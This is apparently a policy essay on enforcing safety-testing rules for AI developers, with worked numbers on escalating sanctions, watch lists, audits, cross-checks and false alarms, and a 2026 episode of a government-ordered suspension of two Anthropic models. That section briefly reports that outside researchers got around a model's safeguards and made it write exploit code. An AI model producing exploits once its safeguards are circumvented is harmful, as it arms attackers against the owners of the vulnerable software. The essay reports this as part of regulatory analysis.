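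Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of 30 articles, found too little evidence to make a general case for or against the pyramid as a whole. It did find that front-line staff need guidance or training to use their extra discretion consistently. Shimshack and Ward (2005) provide evidence on the lower levels. They studied the enforcement of American water-pollution rules and estimated that one additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, as other plants learned that the regulator was willing to penalize violations. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Warnings to AI developers will probably work only if all developers have seen a warning lead to a fine.

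### Where the pyramid fails

If a regulator always responds first with a question, a first offense carries almost no penalty. With four random audits a year, a violator has a 20% chance of being caught each year. A strategic developer that expects only a question can skip its tests every year until it is caught, which takes five years on average and earns it $250 million. The first response should therefore depend on the evidence. An ambiguous rule or a missing file justifies a question, but forged logs justify an immediate fine because forgery is deliberate. Even for a first offense, a developer that gained by releasing early should give up the gain.

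*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main objections. One is that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, escalating step by step may not be feasible, and the regulator may have to go straight to its strongest measures. This is the most serious objection for AI, because the first violation might cause the disaster. A regulator can partly answer it by separating protection from punishment. If the 20 missing tests concern biological weapons, it can suspend the model until someone has run them, whatever the reason they are missing, and decide afterwards whether to fine anybody. A suspension that ends as soon as the model passes implies no guilt, although it delays an honest developer.

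The pyramid also needs repeated contact between regulator and company, which Baldwin and Black note is missing in some industries. Twelve developers under permanent supervision meet this condition better than thousands of factories do. But the pyramid's tit-for-tat strategy rests on a model by Scholz, whose *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* found that cooperation depends on firms caring enough about future enforcement to give up short-term gains from evasion. A developer that believes the next release will decide the whole race may not care enough.

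They also object that several regulators can send a firm confused signals. A large AI developer may answer to California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission for the same tests. If each begins with a friendly question and none tells the others, the developer is treated as a first-time offender four times. A shared record of findings would close this gap at little cost.

The most severe sanction can also be too drastic to use. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's license, and withdrawing an AI model that thousands of businesses rely on would be similar. A regulator would be more believable if it threatened to stop sales to new customers or to switch off one feature, such as the model's ability to act on websites without supervision, for ten days.

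Basing the response on cooperation alone can also be unfair, because a polite company that did great harm may be treated more leniently than a rude one with a trivial fault. Braithwaite later refined the scheme so that the regulator negotiates with virtuous firms, deters calculating ones and stops incompetent ones from operating. This assumes the regulator can tell the three apart, which it often cannot do with AI developers when it first finds a problem. The seriousness of the problem should set the minimum response, and the developer's behavior should determine what is added to it.

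### More inspection for a bad record

The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 how a regulator could use firms' records to get more compliance from small fines. His model divides firms into an ordinary group and a watch group, which faces more inspections and larger fines. A firm moves to the watch group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and it can return only after an inspection finds it following them.

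Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University. In one version, following the rule cost 200 experimental dollars each period.

| | Ordinary group | Watch group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per period | 10 | 150 |
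| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |
| Way out | Caught violators move to the watch group | 90% chance of return after a clean inspection |

In any single period, cheating is cheaper than complying in both groups. Even in the watch group, the expected fine is 150, while complying costs 200. But a firm in the watch group stays there as long as it cheats, while one that complies has a 45% chance each period of returning to the ordinary group, where cheating costs almost nothing. If each period counts 10% less than the one before, complying is the better choice for a firm in the watch group, which can expect total costs of 877 if it complies whenever it is in that group and 1,500 if it never complies.

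The chance of leaving the watch group after a clean inspection matters as much as the fine. If that chance falls from 90% to 10%, complying while watched costs the firm 1,737 in total, and it does better to cheat forever. The students moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than the model predicts. In the watch group, they broke the rule 37% of the time when leaving was easy (the model predicts never) and 49% of the time when it was hard (the model predicts always).

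In the model, the firm complies only while it is being watched. With these figures, it spends 69% of its time in the ordinary group, where it cheats. In the experiment, students in the ordinary group cheated 89% of the time. An environmental agency may accept this because some compliance is better than none, but an AI regulator worried about a single catastrophe can't.

In the model, the American fines are still too small to deter a developer from skipping its tests. Even if California fined a developer $1 million every year with certainty, all the future fines would be worth only $10 million today at the same discount rate, while the developer gains $50 million by skipping its tests once.

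Watch status could add to the deterrent effect of a small fine if being on the list were itself costly. With a 20% chance of being caught, the violator in the example must stand to lose $250 million to be deterred. If the law capped fines at $150 million, a year on the watch list would have to cost the developer another $100 million, for example because an outsider had to rerun its tests before every release. A developer that the regulator listed by mistake would pay that cost too, so the list needs a quick appeal process.

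Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results assume that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs, and may not hold otherwise. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it moves firms into the watch group at random and releases them only after a clean inspection. An AI regulator could copy the exit rule by examining any developer its lottery picks until that developer passes.

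*Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies a regulator that uses past infractions to decide whom to monitor, and whose monitoring also determines which infractions it sees. If the regulator thinks only of the present, its historical data are worthless. A regulator that also monitors in order to learn does better, and its interest in learning commits it to keep checking when a regulator interested only in catching violators would have stopped. This helps somewhat with the temptation to skip audits that find nothing.

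### Escalation against American air polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state partners run a system of this kind for air pollution. They classify plants as compliant, ordinary violators or "high priority violators", and inspections and fines increase with each status. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how effective this escalation is.

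Their working paper follows a Texas oil refinery through the system. In 2011, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the pipeline leaked benzene. Because the leak came from an unauthorized source, the refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012, it paid twice the usual fine for a minor release much like its earlier ones. It lost the violator status in 2013, after making two investments, including better equipment for monitoring its emissions.

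Blundell and colleagues used records from 2007 to 2013 on nearly all plants in heavily polluting industries to estimate what inspections, fines, high priority violator status and cleaner equipment cost each plant. They then simulated a system in which enforcement did not escalate. With the same total fines, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep damage at its actual level, the agency would have to collect 519% more in fines. A 2019 draft estimated that high priority violator status was as costly to a plant as an extra $10,900 in fines per quarter, possibly because it hurt the plant's local reputation. Making fines rise even more steeply would have changed little.

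These large effects come from a model fitted to plants' behavior, so they depend on the model being roughly right. The setting also suits escalation unusually well, because small violations are frequent enough to build up a record and a plant can usually fix the cause by buying equipment. With twelve AI developers, it would take years to build an informative record. The refinery's way off the list is still worth copying. It improved its monitoring, and an AI developer could do the same by installing test logs that it cannot alter.

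### Lighter checks for a good record

Many agencies also reward good records with lighter checks. After the attacks of September 2001, the American customs service offered fewer border inspections to importers that secured their supply chains, and the European Union has a similar scheme for trusted traders. Since 1982, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has exempted sites approved under its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections, though it still visits after a complaint or a death. Under cooperative tax compliance, which the Netherlands introduced in 2005, large companies tell the tax office early about doubtful questions and in return get quick answers and fewer audits later.

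Agencies have trouble showing that membership in these programs makes anyone behave better. OSHA's members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a site normally needs a below-average rate to join, so the difference mostly reflects whom the agency admitted. In 2009, Congress's audit agency found that some members had injury rates above their industry's average and that OSHA had let others stay after fatal accidents. In 2017, it reported that the customs service's data were too unreliable to show whether trusted traders received the benefits they were promised. The tax schemes attract companies that have little to hide, so comparing members with non-members is misleading there too. An agency could test whether membership improves behavior by admitting a random half of its qualified applicants and comparing the two halves.

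For honest and careless developers, a clean record is useful evidence that the company is competent. But a strategic developer that obeys only because of the checks builds up the same record as an honest one, and it loses its reason to obey when the checks stop.

In the example, four audits a year keep a strategic developer honest. Suppose that after three clean years the regulator cuts its audit rate from one in three to one in twelve. The yearly chance of being caught drops to 5%, and the expected loss under a $300 million penalty from $60 million to $15 million. The developer can now expect to gain $35 million a year by cheating, and the regulator would need a penalty of more than $1 billion to stop it. The clean record cost the developer nothing extra, because it would have complied in those three years anyway. The developer can also wait to cheat until the release on which skipping the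 tests is worth most.

Discounts on penalties carry a similar risk. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show in *Profitable Misconduct* that when deterrence is already weak, reducing penalties for companies that have compliance programs or report themselves can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. A strategic developer would see a compliance department as an inexpensive way to reduce its penalties if caught.

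In Europe, a developer can get some trust before it has any record by signing the code of practice. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code. That is reasonable as long as the Commission does more than read signatories' own accounts of their adherence.

Trusted status should reduce a developer's paperwork without reducing its chance of being caught in a violation. The regulator could offer trusted developers shorter forms, faster rulings on unclear rules and a fixed contact person, while keeping them in the same random draw for spot checks as everyone else. Losing these benefits after a violation would add to the penalty.

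### When a sanctioned firm redesigns the violation

After a sanction, a firm may change its offense just enough that the regulator has to discover it again. None of these schemes allows for this, because they all assume that the firm either stops or repeats the same offense. For example, a developer ordered to test every new model might call the next one an update. If the regulator then rules that updates must be tested too, the developer might release its next model first to a few "research partners".

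Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a contest between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology. The firm decides whether to do harm and, once sanctioned, whether to pay for a redesign that the regulator must detect again. When sanctions are limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognizes the violation and then stop, or keep redesigning.

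Some invented figures show why. Suppose a violation earns the firm $10 million a month until the regulator recognizes it, the fine is $15 million, and each redesign costs $25 million. Starting the violation is profitable if the regulator takes more than a month and a half to recognize it. Redesigning it is profitable only if the regulator takes more than four months to recognize the new version, because the firm must recover the $25 million redesign cost and the next $15 million fine.

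| Time the regulator needs to recognize a violation | What the firm does | Cases in the first year | Months of harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Redesigns every time | 1 | 12 |
| 6 months | Redesigns every time | 2 | 12 |
| 3 months | Stops after the first fine | 1 | 3 |
| 1 month | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the time from twelve months to six doubles the regulator's caseload but prevents no harm. Cutting it to three ends the harm after one case. A regulator that judged its monitoring by the number of violations found would count the first cut as a success and the second as a failure.

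Firms can use AI too. If it cut the cost of a redesign from $25 million to $5 million, redesigning would be profitable whenever the regulator took more than two months. The regulator that needed three months would again face a year of harm, with four cases to handle. In Jin and colleagues' model, cheaper redesign likewise raises the level of monitoring needed for deterrence. Their paper is purely theoretical, so nobody knows what that level is for AI developers, or whether any regulator is near it.

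A small agency could still act on the result by concentrating its effort. It may be unable to recognize new violations within three months at all twelve developers, but it could probably do so at the one it has just sanctioned by placing examiners there for a year. It can also write its orders around the purpose of the rule. An order to test "any system more capable than the last one tested", whatever the company calls it and whoever gets to use it, leaves the company fewer ways to redesign its conduct to avoid the order.

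More detection software won't help if there are too few people to review what it flags. Jin and colleagues find that, in that case, the software's rate of false alarms matters as much as how many violations it detects. Suppose it flags 40 items a month, of which four are real violations, and the staff can review 20. They will reach about half of the real violations. Cutting the false alarms from 36 to 18 would let the same staff reach nine in ten.

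## What oversight costs honest developers

A false alarm takes up the time of the regulator's staff and of an honest developer, which has to find the logs, brief its lawyers and answer the questions. Eleven of the twelve developers in the example ran all their tests, and together they bear most of the burden of finding the one that did not. Officials have estimated some of that burden in money, but their estimates mostly leave out losses from delayed releases and stolen secrets, which can cost a developer far more.

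### Staff and fees

In August 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) published the state Department of Justice's estimate that SB 53 would cost the department $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The estimate covered a draft that gave the department more work than the final law does, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the figures for the final text. The figures are probably too high for the department, and they leave out costs to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles the incident reports.

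Both analyses count only the state's costs. The bill's sponsors described the burden on developers as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That is plausible for companies that published safety frameworks and model reports before the law existed, but less plausible for a company that has done neither.

New York and Illinois pass administrative costs on to large developers. In New York, each developer pays a pro rata share of what the Department of Financial Services spends on the disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If New York spent as much as California does on its eight staff, and twelve developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $167,000 a year.

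The official estimates for the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance would cost roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. The German figure is dozens of times higher, so neither is a safe guide. The code of practice for the most capable models gives no figure, saying only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

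The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft of the rules would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 computing operations. For a $1 billion investment, that is $700,000 to $13.4 million. The final act differs from the draft. The nonprofit was arguing for stricter rules, but it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

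These figures don't include a close outside examination. In the example, a full audit costs $3 million and also takes up the time of the developer's own staff. If ten employees spend two months on it and each costs the company $1 million a year, the developer gives up another $1.7 million of work. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more at higher levels of assurance, although automation may lower some of the costs.

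### Why small companies pay more in proportion

An audit that costs $4.7 million in fees and staff time uses about 0.8% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $600 million, and less than 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The smaller company's model may be simpler to examine, but the auditors still have to read its framework, check its logs and interview its staff.

Food safety rules also cost small producers a larger share of their sales. In a 2018 study for the US Department of Agriculture, *Estimated Costs for Fruit and Vegetable Producers To Comply With the Food Safety Modernization Act's Produce Rule*, John Bovay, Peyton Ferrier and Chen Zhen estimated that complying would cost the smallest farms fully covered by the rule roughly 7% of their sales, and the largest well under 1%. Training workers and keeping records costs a small farm much more per crate than it costs a large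 one.

Congress had foreseen the problem, and the 2011 act gives lighter duties to producers with less than $500,000 in yearly food sales if they sell most of their food directly to consumers or to local shops and restaurants. This saves small producers money, but their customers get less protection. The revenue threshold in the three American AI laws involves the same tradeoff, but it is a worse one there because a small company can own a very capable model. Eunews (2025) reports that the European Commission has also proposed simpler technical documentation for smaller companies under the AI Act, and expects this to save at least €225 million a year.

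A regulator can instead check every developer equally and split the cost in proportion to revenue. Suppose it audited all twelve developers at a total cost of $36 million, and their combined revenue was $200 billion. The developer with $600 million in revenue would pay $108,000 toward the audits instead of $3 million, though it would still have to supply the staff time.

### What the government ordered in June 2026, and what it asked for

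On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny access to both to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

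The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers, which the government had not required. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to its own older models and to competitors' models, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, nearly three weeks without Fable 5 improved safety very little. Anthropic is an interested party, but it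 reports that the Commerce Department's testing center examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding, so the episode still affects honest users.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI was not under an order to limit the release. It wrote that it did so at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's center ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

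OpenAI could legally have refused. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days (Fortune (2026)), and it barred compulsory licensing. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official said of the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. But OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best product two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to think that refusing a request might lead to an order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It also notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August without making it public, which leaves honest developers unable to plan releases around its rules.

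### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, a fifth of it from its newest model. Withdrawing that model for 19 days costs the developer about $104 million in sales, or about $52 million if half of the model's customers switch to its older models. Even the lower figure is 17 times the price of a full audit.

A ban can keep harming a developer after the government lifts it. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that similar government actions could happen again and could harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting firm FutureSearch tried to estimate that risk in dollars. After the government lifted the ban, its bad-case estimate of Anthropic's value in 90 days recovered from about $627 billion toward $720 billion, while its middle estimate held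 near $1.1 trillion. It expected half to three quarters of the drop in the bad-case estimate to reverse, and the rest to remain because the government had set a precedent. These figures are one firm's forecast and do not measure an actual loss.

The cost of a review depends more on when it starts than on how long it takes. If officials spend 30 days testing a model while the developer is still running its own final tests, the review may not delay the release at all. If they start after the developer has finished, the same 30 days cost the company in the example up to $164 million. Withdrawing a model already on sale is worse, since customers have built products on it.

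Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would need written reasons, a quick way to contest them, and a date on which a hold lapses unless officials renew it. A regulator needs to be able to act on incomplete evidence, because proof of danger may arrive too late, but a hold based on suspicion should be short.

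### Who gets ahead in the meantime

RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and benefit Chinese rivals. The same worry had shaped the executive order. Lawfare describes it as the loudest public objection to the draft, and the version Trump signed gave the government a shorter period of access than the 90 days first proposed.

How much a delay helps a rival depends on how close the rival is. A competitor six months behind closes about a tenth of the gap during a 19-day ban, while a competitor two weeks behind takes the lead. A short hold therefore probably helps the nearest competitor most, and that may well be another American company. Repeated holds on the same few companies would substantially help foreign developers.

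Selective holds also give developers a reason to hide their models from officials. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before officials asked it to limit the release. Officials would have had no reason to ask this of a less scrupulous developer that showed them nothing. In the example, the twelfth developer already gains weeks by skipping tests, and it would gain more if its candid competitors also had to wait. Basing the government's early access on a model's measured abilities or the computing used to train it would fix this, because all twelve developers would hand over their models at the same stage.

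### Secrets and model weights

An examiner who reads everything sees a developer's training methods, unreleased products and the known weaknesses in its safeguards. Every extra copy of this material gives thieves another chance to steal it, and regulators have lost company secrets before. In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had filed for approval of their Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In 2016 hackers entered the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders made more than $4 million from the unpublished company results the hackers found.

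Suppose a developer's secrets are worth $200 million to it, and each organization that holds a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it each year. One copy then adds $2 million a year to the developer's expected losses. If an outside auditor, the European Commission and three states each held a copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9% a year and the expected loss would be almost $10 million, about twice the full cost of an audit.

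Most of this risk comes from copying, and examiners can often work without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize documents that are too sensitive to share. Auditors can run their tests on the developer's own machines, so model weights never have to leave the building. But the auditors then have to trust those machines, which gives a strategic developer a reason to claim secrecy even if it has no secrets to protect. A regulator should let developers choose among several secure ways of showing evidence but not excuse them from showing it.

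An unredacted audit report is a secret worth stealing because it puts the faults that auditors found in a single file. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois requires developers to keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

### How often a flag is wrong

When violators are rare, even a good screen can flag more honest developers than violators. Suppose one of the twelve developers is a violator, and the regulator runs a yearly screen that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of honest developers. On average, it flags 0.8 violators and 1.1 honest developers (10% of eleven) a year, so 42% of its 1.9 flags are correct.

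| Screen | Flags a year | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.9 | 42% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 2.05 | 46% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.02 | 78% |
| Two independent screens of the first kind, both of which must flag | 0.75 | 85% |

Catching more violators barely raises the share of flags that are correct, because eleven honest developers account for most of the flags. Reducing wrongful flags raises it far more. Requiring a second independent check to confirm each flag raises it most, but lets more violators through, because only 64% of them fail both checks. The second check should use different evidence from the first, such as test logs.

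With the first screen, the regulator has a 69% chance each year of flagging at least one honest developer, and each honest developer has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once within five years. The cost of a flag depends on whether it becomes public. If public suspicion would lose a company $100 million in business, the expected cost to each honest developer would be $10 million a year if every flag became public, and $500,000 if only one in twenty did. The regulator should therefore keep the first stage private and, if a case becomes public, announce a clearance as prominently as it would a violation.

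Vague rules raise the rate of wrongful flags, because auditors applying a loose standard will disagree and an honest developer can get the stricter one. CNHI reports that during the debate in Illinois, a TechNet representative objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

### Keeping violators out and honest developers in

The "fine window" described earlier is the range of fines that deter cheats without driving honest developers away. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask more generally when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can write rules that lead every violator to stay out of the market and every compliant company to enter it.

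In one proposed scheme, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licenses, each capping its holder's earnings at a level that depends on how the model does in testing. Suppose the fee is $10 million, and a license lets its holder earn $30 million if the model passes and nothing if it fails. A violator whose model passes 30% of the time would earn $9 million on average, less than the fee, so it stays out. A compliant developer whose model passes 90% of the time would earn $27 million on average, so it enters. The regulator doesn't have to identify the violators. But one compliant developer in ten fails by bad luck and loses $10 million, which a large company can absorb and a small one may not survive.

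The researchers proved that such a scheme exists only if any random mixture of rule-breaking conduct also breaks the rules (with a technical condition about borderline cases). Checklists often fail this requirement. Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous answers to at most 10% of test questions on biology and at most 10% on hacking. A developer has one model that gives dangerous answers to 12% of the biology questions and none of the hacking questions, and another that does the reverse. Both break the rule. If the developer sends each question to one of the two models at random, with equal probability, the rate of dangerous answers averages 6% on both tests, and the developer passes without having improved either model.

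Another developer might have a single model that honestly scores 6% on both. An outside tester can't tell the two companies apart, so the regulator must either admit both or exclude both. The regulator could limit the sum of the two scores, for example to 10%. Each bad model would then fail, as would the mixture, while an honest developer that scores 4% on each test would pass. The developer with 6% on each would also fail, but it can read the stricter limit in advance and work toward it.

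Real inspectors can also read the logs to see which model answered each question, although the theory assumes they see only outputs. The theory further assumes that companies enter the market only when they expect to profit, so a reckless developer could still enter. The researchers tested their method on rules about fairness and about models that rely on misleading patterns in data, not on tests for dangerous abilities.

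### How people behave after a clean audit

An audit that finds nothing may still change how an honest party behaves. In *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits* (2012), Norman Gemmell and Marisa Ratto followed people whom the British tax authority had picked at random for audit. Those caught underreporting declared more afterwards, while those cleared declared less than comparable people who had not been audited.

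Sebastian Beer, Matthias Kasper, Erich Kirchler and Brian Erard (2020) found the same split among about 7,500 self-employed Americans in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* Taxpayers who had to pay more after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they would have without it. Those who did not have to pay more reported about 15% less.

Several things could explain the drop. Some people with clean results may have been evaders who learned from the audit what auditors miss. Others may have decided that a second audit was unlikely to come soon. Honest taxpayers who spent weeks finding receipts may have resented it and stopped giving the tax office the benefit of the doubt, or they may have discovered a deduction they had never claimed. Only resentment is a loss of goodwill in the ordinary sense, and its effect cannot be separated from the others using the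 tax data.

The drop may also be smaller than these studies suggest. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw used random audits of more than 53,000 British returns and found that audits raised the tax people reported for five years, and that only people who had made errors changed their behavior. Because this study is larger and relies on random selection, it deserves more weight on what random audits do. The American audits were ordinary audits, which usually start from something suspicious on a return. People may accept being picked at random more easily than being suspected, though no one has tested that on AI developers.

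An AI regulator depends on goodwill more than a tax office does, because developers report much of the information it wants voluntarily. A developer in California that feels badly treated can stop reporting near misses without breaking the state's AI law. The regulator can reduce this risk with little effort by telling a developer why it was chosen, finishing the examination on the promised date and sending a written statement of what the examiners checked and found in order. It should not promise a year without another examination, since some taxpayers seem to have assumed they would get one after an audit.

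### The costs of each regime

Besides trust but verify, random audits and targeted inspections, a fourth option is universal review, in which examiners look closely at every developer every year. The table uses the example's prices of $50,000 for a cross-check and $3 million for a full examination, and assumes that one of the twelve developers is a violator. In the table, targeted inspection means cross-checking every developer and fully examining those the first screen flags, an average of 1.9.

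| Regime | Yearly bill for checks | Honest developers examined in full | Heaviest cost, and who bears it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust but verify | $4.2 million | At most one | Paperwork, for all twelve, and most in proportion for the smallest | One form for every jurisdiction |
| Random audit | $12 million | 3.7 on average | Staff time and exposed secrets, for those the lottery picks | Sampling claims instead of whole companies |
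| Targeted inspection | $6.3 million | 1.1 on average | Suspicion, for honest developers that look unusual | A private second check and a published clearance |
| Universal review | $36 million | 11 | Staff time and exposed secrets, for everyone, and delay if releases have to wait | Testing alongside the developer, with fees set by revenue |

The regimes that cost least overall can be harder on an individual company than more expensive ones. Targeted inspection spares most honest developers, but the one or two picked by mistake have to deal with suspicion as well as an examination. Universal review costs honest developers about $18 million a year in staff time alone, but being examined carries no stigma, and no developer gains a lead because a competitor has to wait. Random audits fall between the two. The IRS canceled its large round of line-by-line tax audits partly because ordinary taxpayers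 objected to the burden. A regulator that samples a few claims from each developer would avoid much of that objection.

### What honest developers get in return

A developer that cheats often gains at its competitors' expense. If $30 million of the twelfth developer's $50 million gain comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the other eleven, each honest developer loses $2.7 million a year. Four random audits would deter the cheat at a cost of $12 million, or $1 million per developer if split equally among all twelve. Each developer also has a one in three chance of being audited, which takes $1.7 million in staff time. An honest developer therefore pays about $1.6 million a year on average, $1.2 million less than it would lose to the cheat. Honest developers lose money on the audits if less than about $17 million of the cheat's gain comes at their expense.

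Honest companies also suffer when a dishonest one causes a disaster. After the salmonella outbreak at Peanut Corporation of America, sales of jarred peanut butter fell by nearly a quarter in early 2009, The New York Times reported, although the leading brands did not use the company's peanuts. Shoppers could not easily tell whose peanuts were in which jar, and customers of AI companies know even less about which developers ran their safety tests. If one developer had a serious accident, the other eleven could lose customers too, and legislators could impose much harsher rules on all of them.

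## Combining the regimes: twelve developers

Outside records, random audits and targeted inspections each miss violators that one of the others would catch, so a regulator will normally want some of all three. The twelve-developer example is small enough to work through in full. Every input is invented, and a real regulator would have to use its own estimates.

### Three ways to use four audits

As before, one of the twelve developers is strategic, the regulator can afford four full audits a year, and an audit reveals the skipped tests 60% of the time. The regulator's staff also compare every developer's report with outside records, and this cross-check reveals the skipped tests 15% of the time.

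With a gain of $50 million and a penalty of $300 million, the catch probability must reach 16.7% to deter the developer. The cross-check alone falls just short, because it gives the developer an expected loss of only $45 million.

Auditing four developers chosen by lottery catches the violator 20% of the time. The regulator could instead audit the four with the highest risk scores, which are based on clues such as late reports. If the scores put the violator in the top four 70% of the time, the audits catch it 42% of the time. But a violator that files on time and leaves no other clues stays out of the top four, so the audits never catch it.

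A mixed plan audits the three developers with the highest scores and a fourth chosen at random from the other nine. Suppose the violator scores in the top three 60% of the time, and an audit of the violator detects the violation 60% of the time. The three score-based audits then catch the violator 36% of the time, and the random audit adds almost three percentage points. If the violator keeps its score out of the top three, only the random audit can catch it, and the probability of catching it drops to 7%.

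| Plan for the four audits | Score works as expected | Violator keeps its score low | Score works, plus cross-check | Score kept low, plus cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four by lottery | 20% | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Four by score | 42% | 0% | 51% | 15% |
| Three by score, one by lottery | 39% | 7% | 48% | 21% |

The regulator has to plan for a violator that keeps its score low, and auditing alone deters that violator only if the regulator assigns all four audits by lottery.

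With the cross-check, the mixed plan is enough to deter a violator with a low score. Such a violator escapes the lottery audit 93.3% of the time and the cross-check 85% of the time, so it escapes both 79.3% of the time. The chance of catching it is therefore 21%, and its expected loss is $62 million, more than the $50 million gain. At $50,000 per developer, cross-checking all twelve costs $600,000, a fifth of the price of one audit.

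The margin is small, and deterrence works only on a developer that correctly estimates its chance of being caught. A developer that wrongly thought it was safe and skipped its tests every year would have an even chance of going undetected for three years.

### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and assumes that the violator keeps its score low. Both plans include the cross-check.

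| Change | Catch probability needed | Four by lottery | Three by score, one by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 32%, deters | 21%, deters |
| Four strategic developers instead of one | 16.7% | 32%, deters | 21%, deters |
| Audits find 30% of violations instead of 60% | 16.7% | 24%, deters | 18%, deters |
| Cross-check catches 5% instead of 15% | 16.7% | 24%, deters | 11%, fails |
| Gain of $75 million instead of $50 million | 25% | 32%, deters | 21%, fails |
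| Penalty of $150 million instead of $300 million | 33% | 32%, fails | 21%, fails |
| Penalty of $1 million | 5,000% | Fails | Fails |

The number of strategic developers does not change either result, because each one faces the same odds whether it is alone or one of four. But a mostly honest industry makes the commitment problem worse, so both plans assume the law guarantees the four audits.

The mixed plan depends less on the quality of its audits than on the cross-check, which provides most of the chance of catching a violator. The single lottery audit seldom reaches the violator, so the audit detection rate could fall to 18% before cheating became worthwhile. The plan fails if the cross-check catches fewer than 10.7% of violators. It also fails if the two checks rely on the same evidence. If a developer could fool both with forged logs, so that audits found only what the cross-check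 had already found, the catch probability would be 15%.

A regulator that does not know how well its cross-check works should therefore start with four audits by lottery, which deter violations even if the cross-check catches nothing. It can then test the cross-check by asking a few cooperative developers to leave known gaps in their reports and counting how many its staff notice. Once the cross-check reliably catches 5.3% of violators, the regulator can safely choose two of the four audits by score. At 10.7% it can choose three by score, and at 16.7% all four.

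Scored audits do not help deter a violator that keeps its score low. One lottery audit and the cross-check alone would give that violator a 19% chance of being caught, for $3.6 million a year instead of $12.6 million. The regulator would spend the other $9 million on finding careless developers and clumsy cheats, who do leave clues. That is probably worth the money, but a legislature should know that it would not deter more careful violators.

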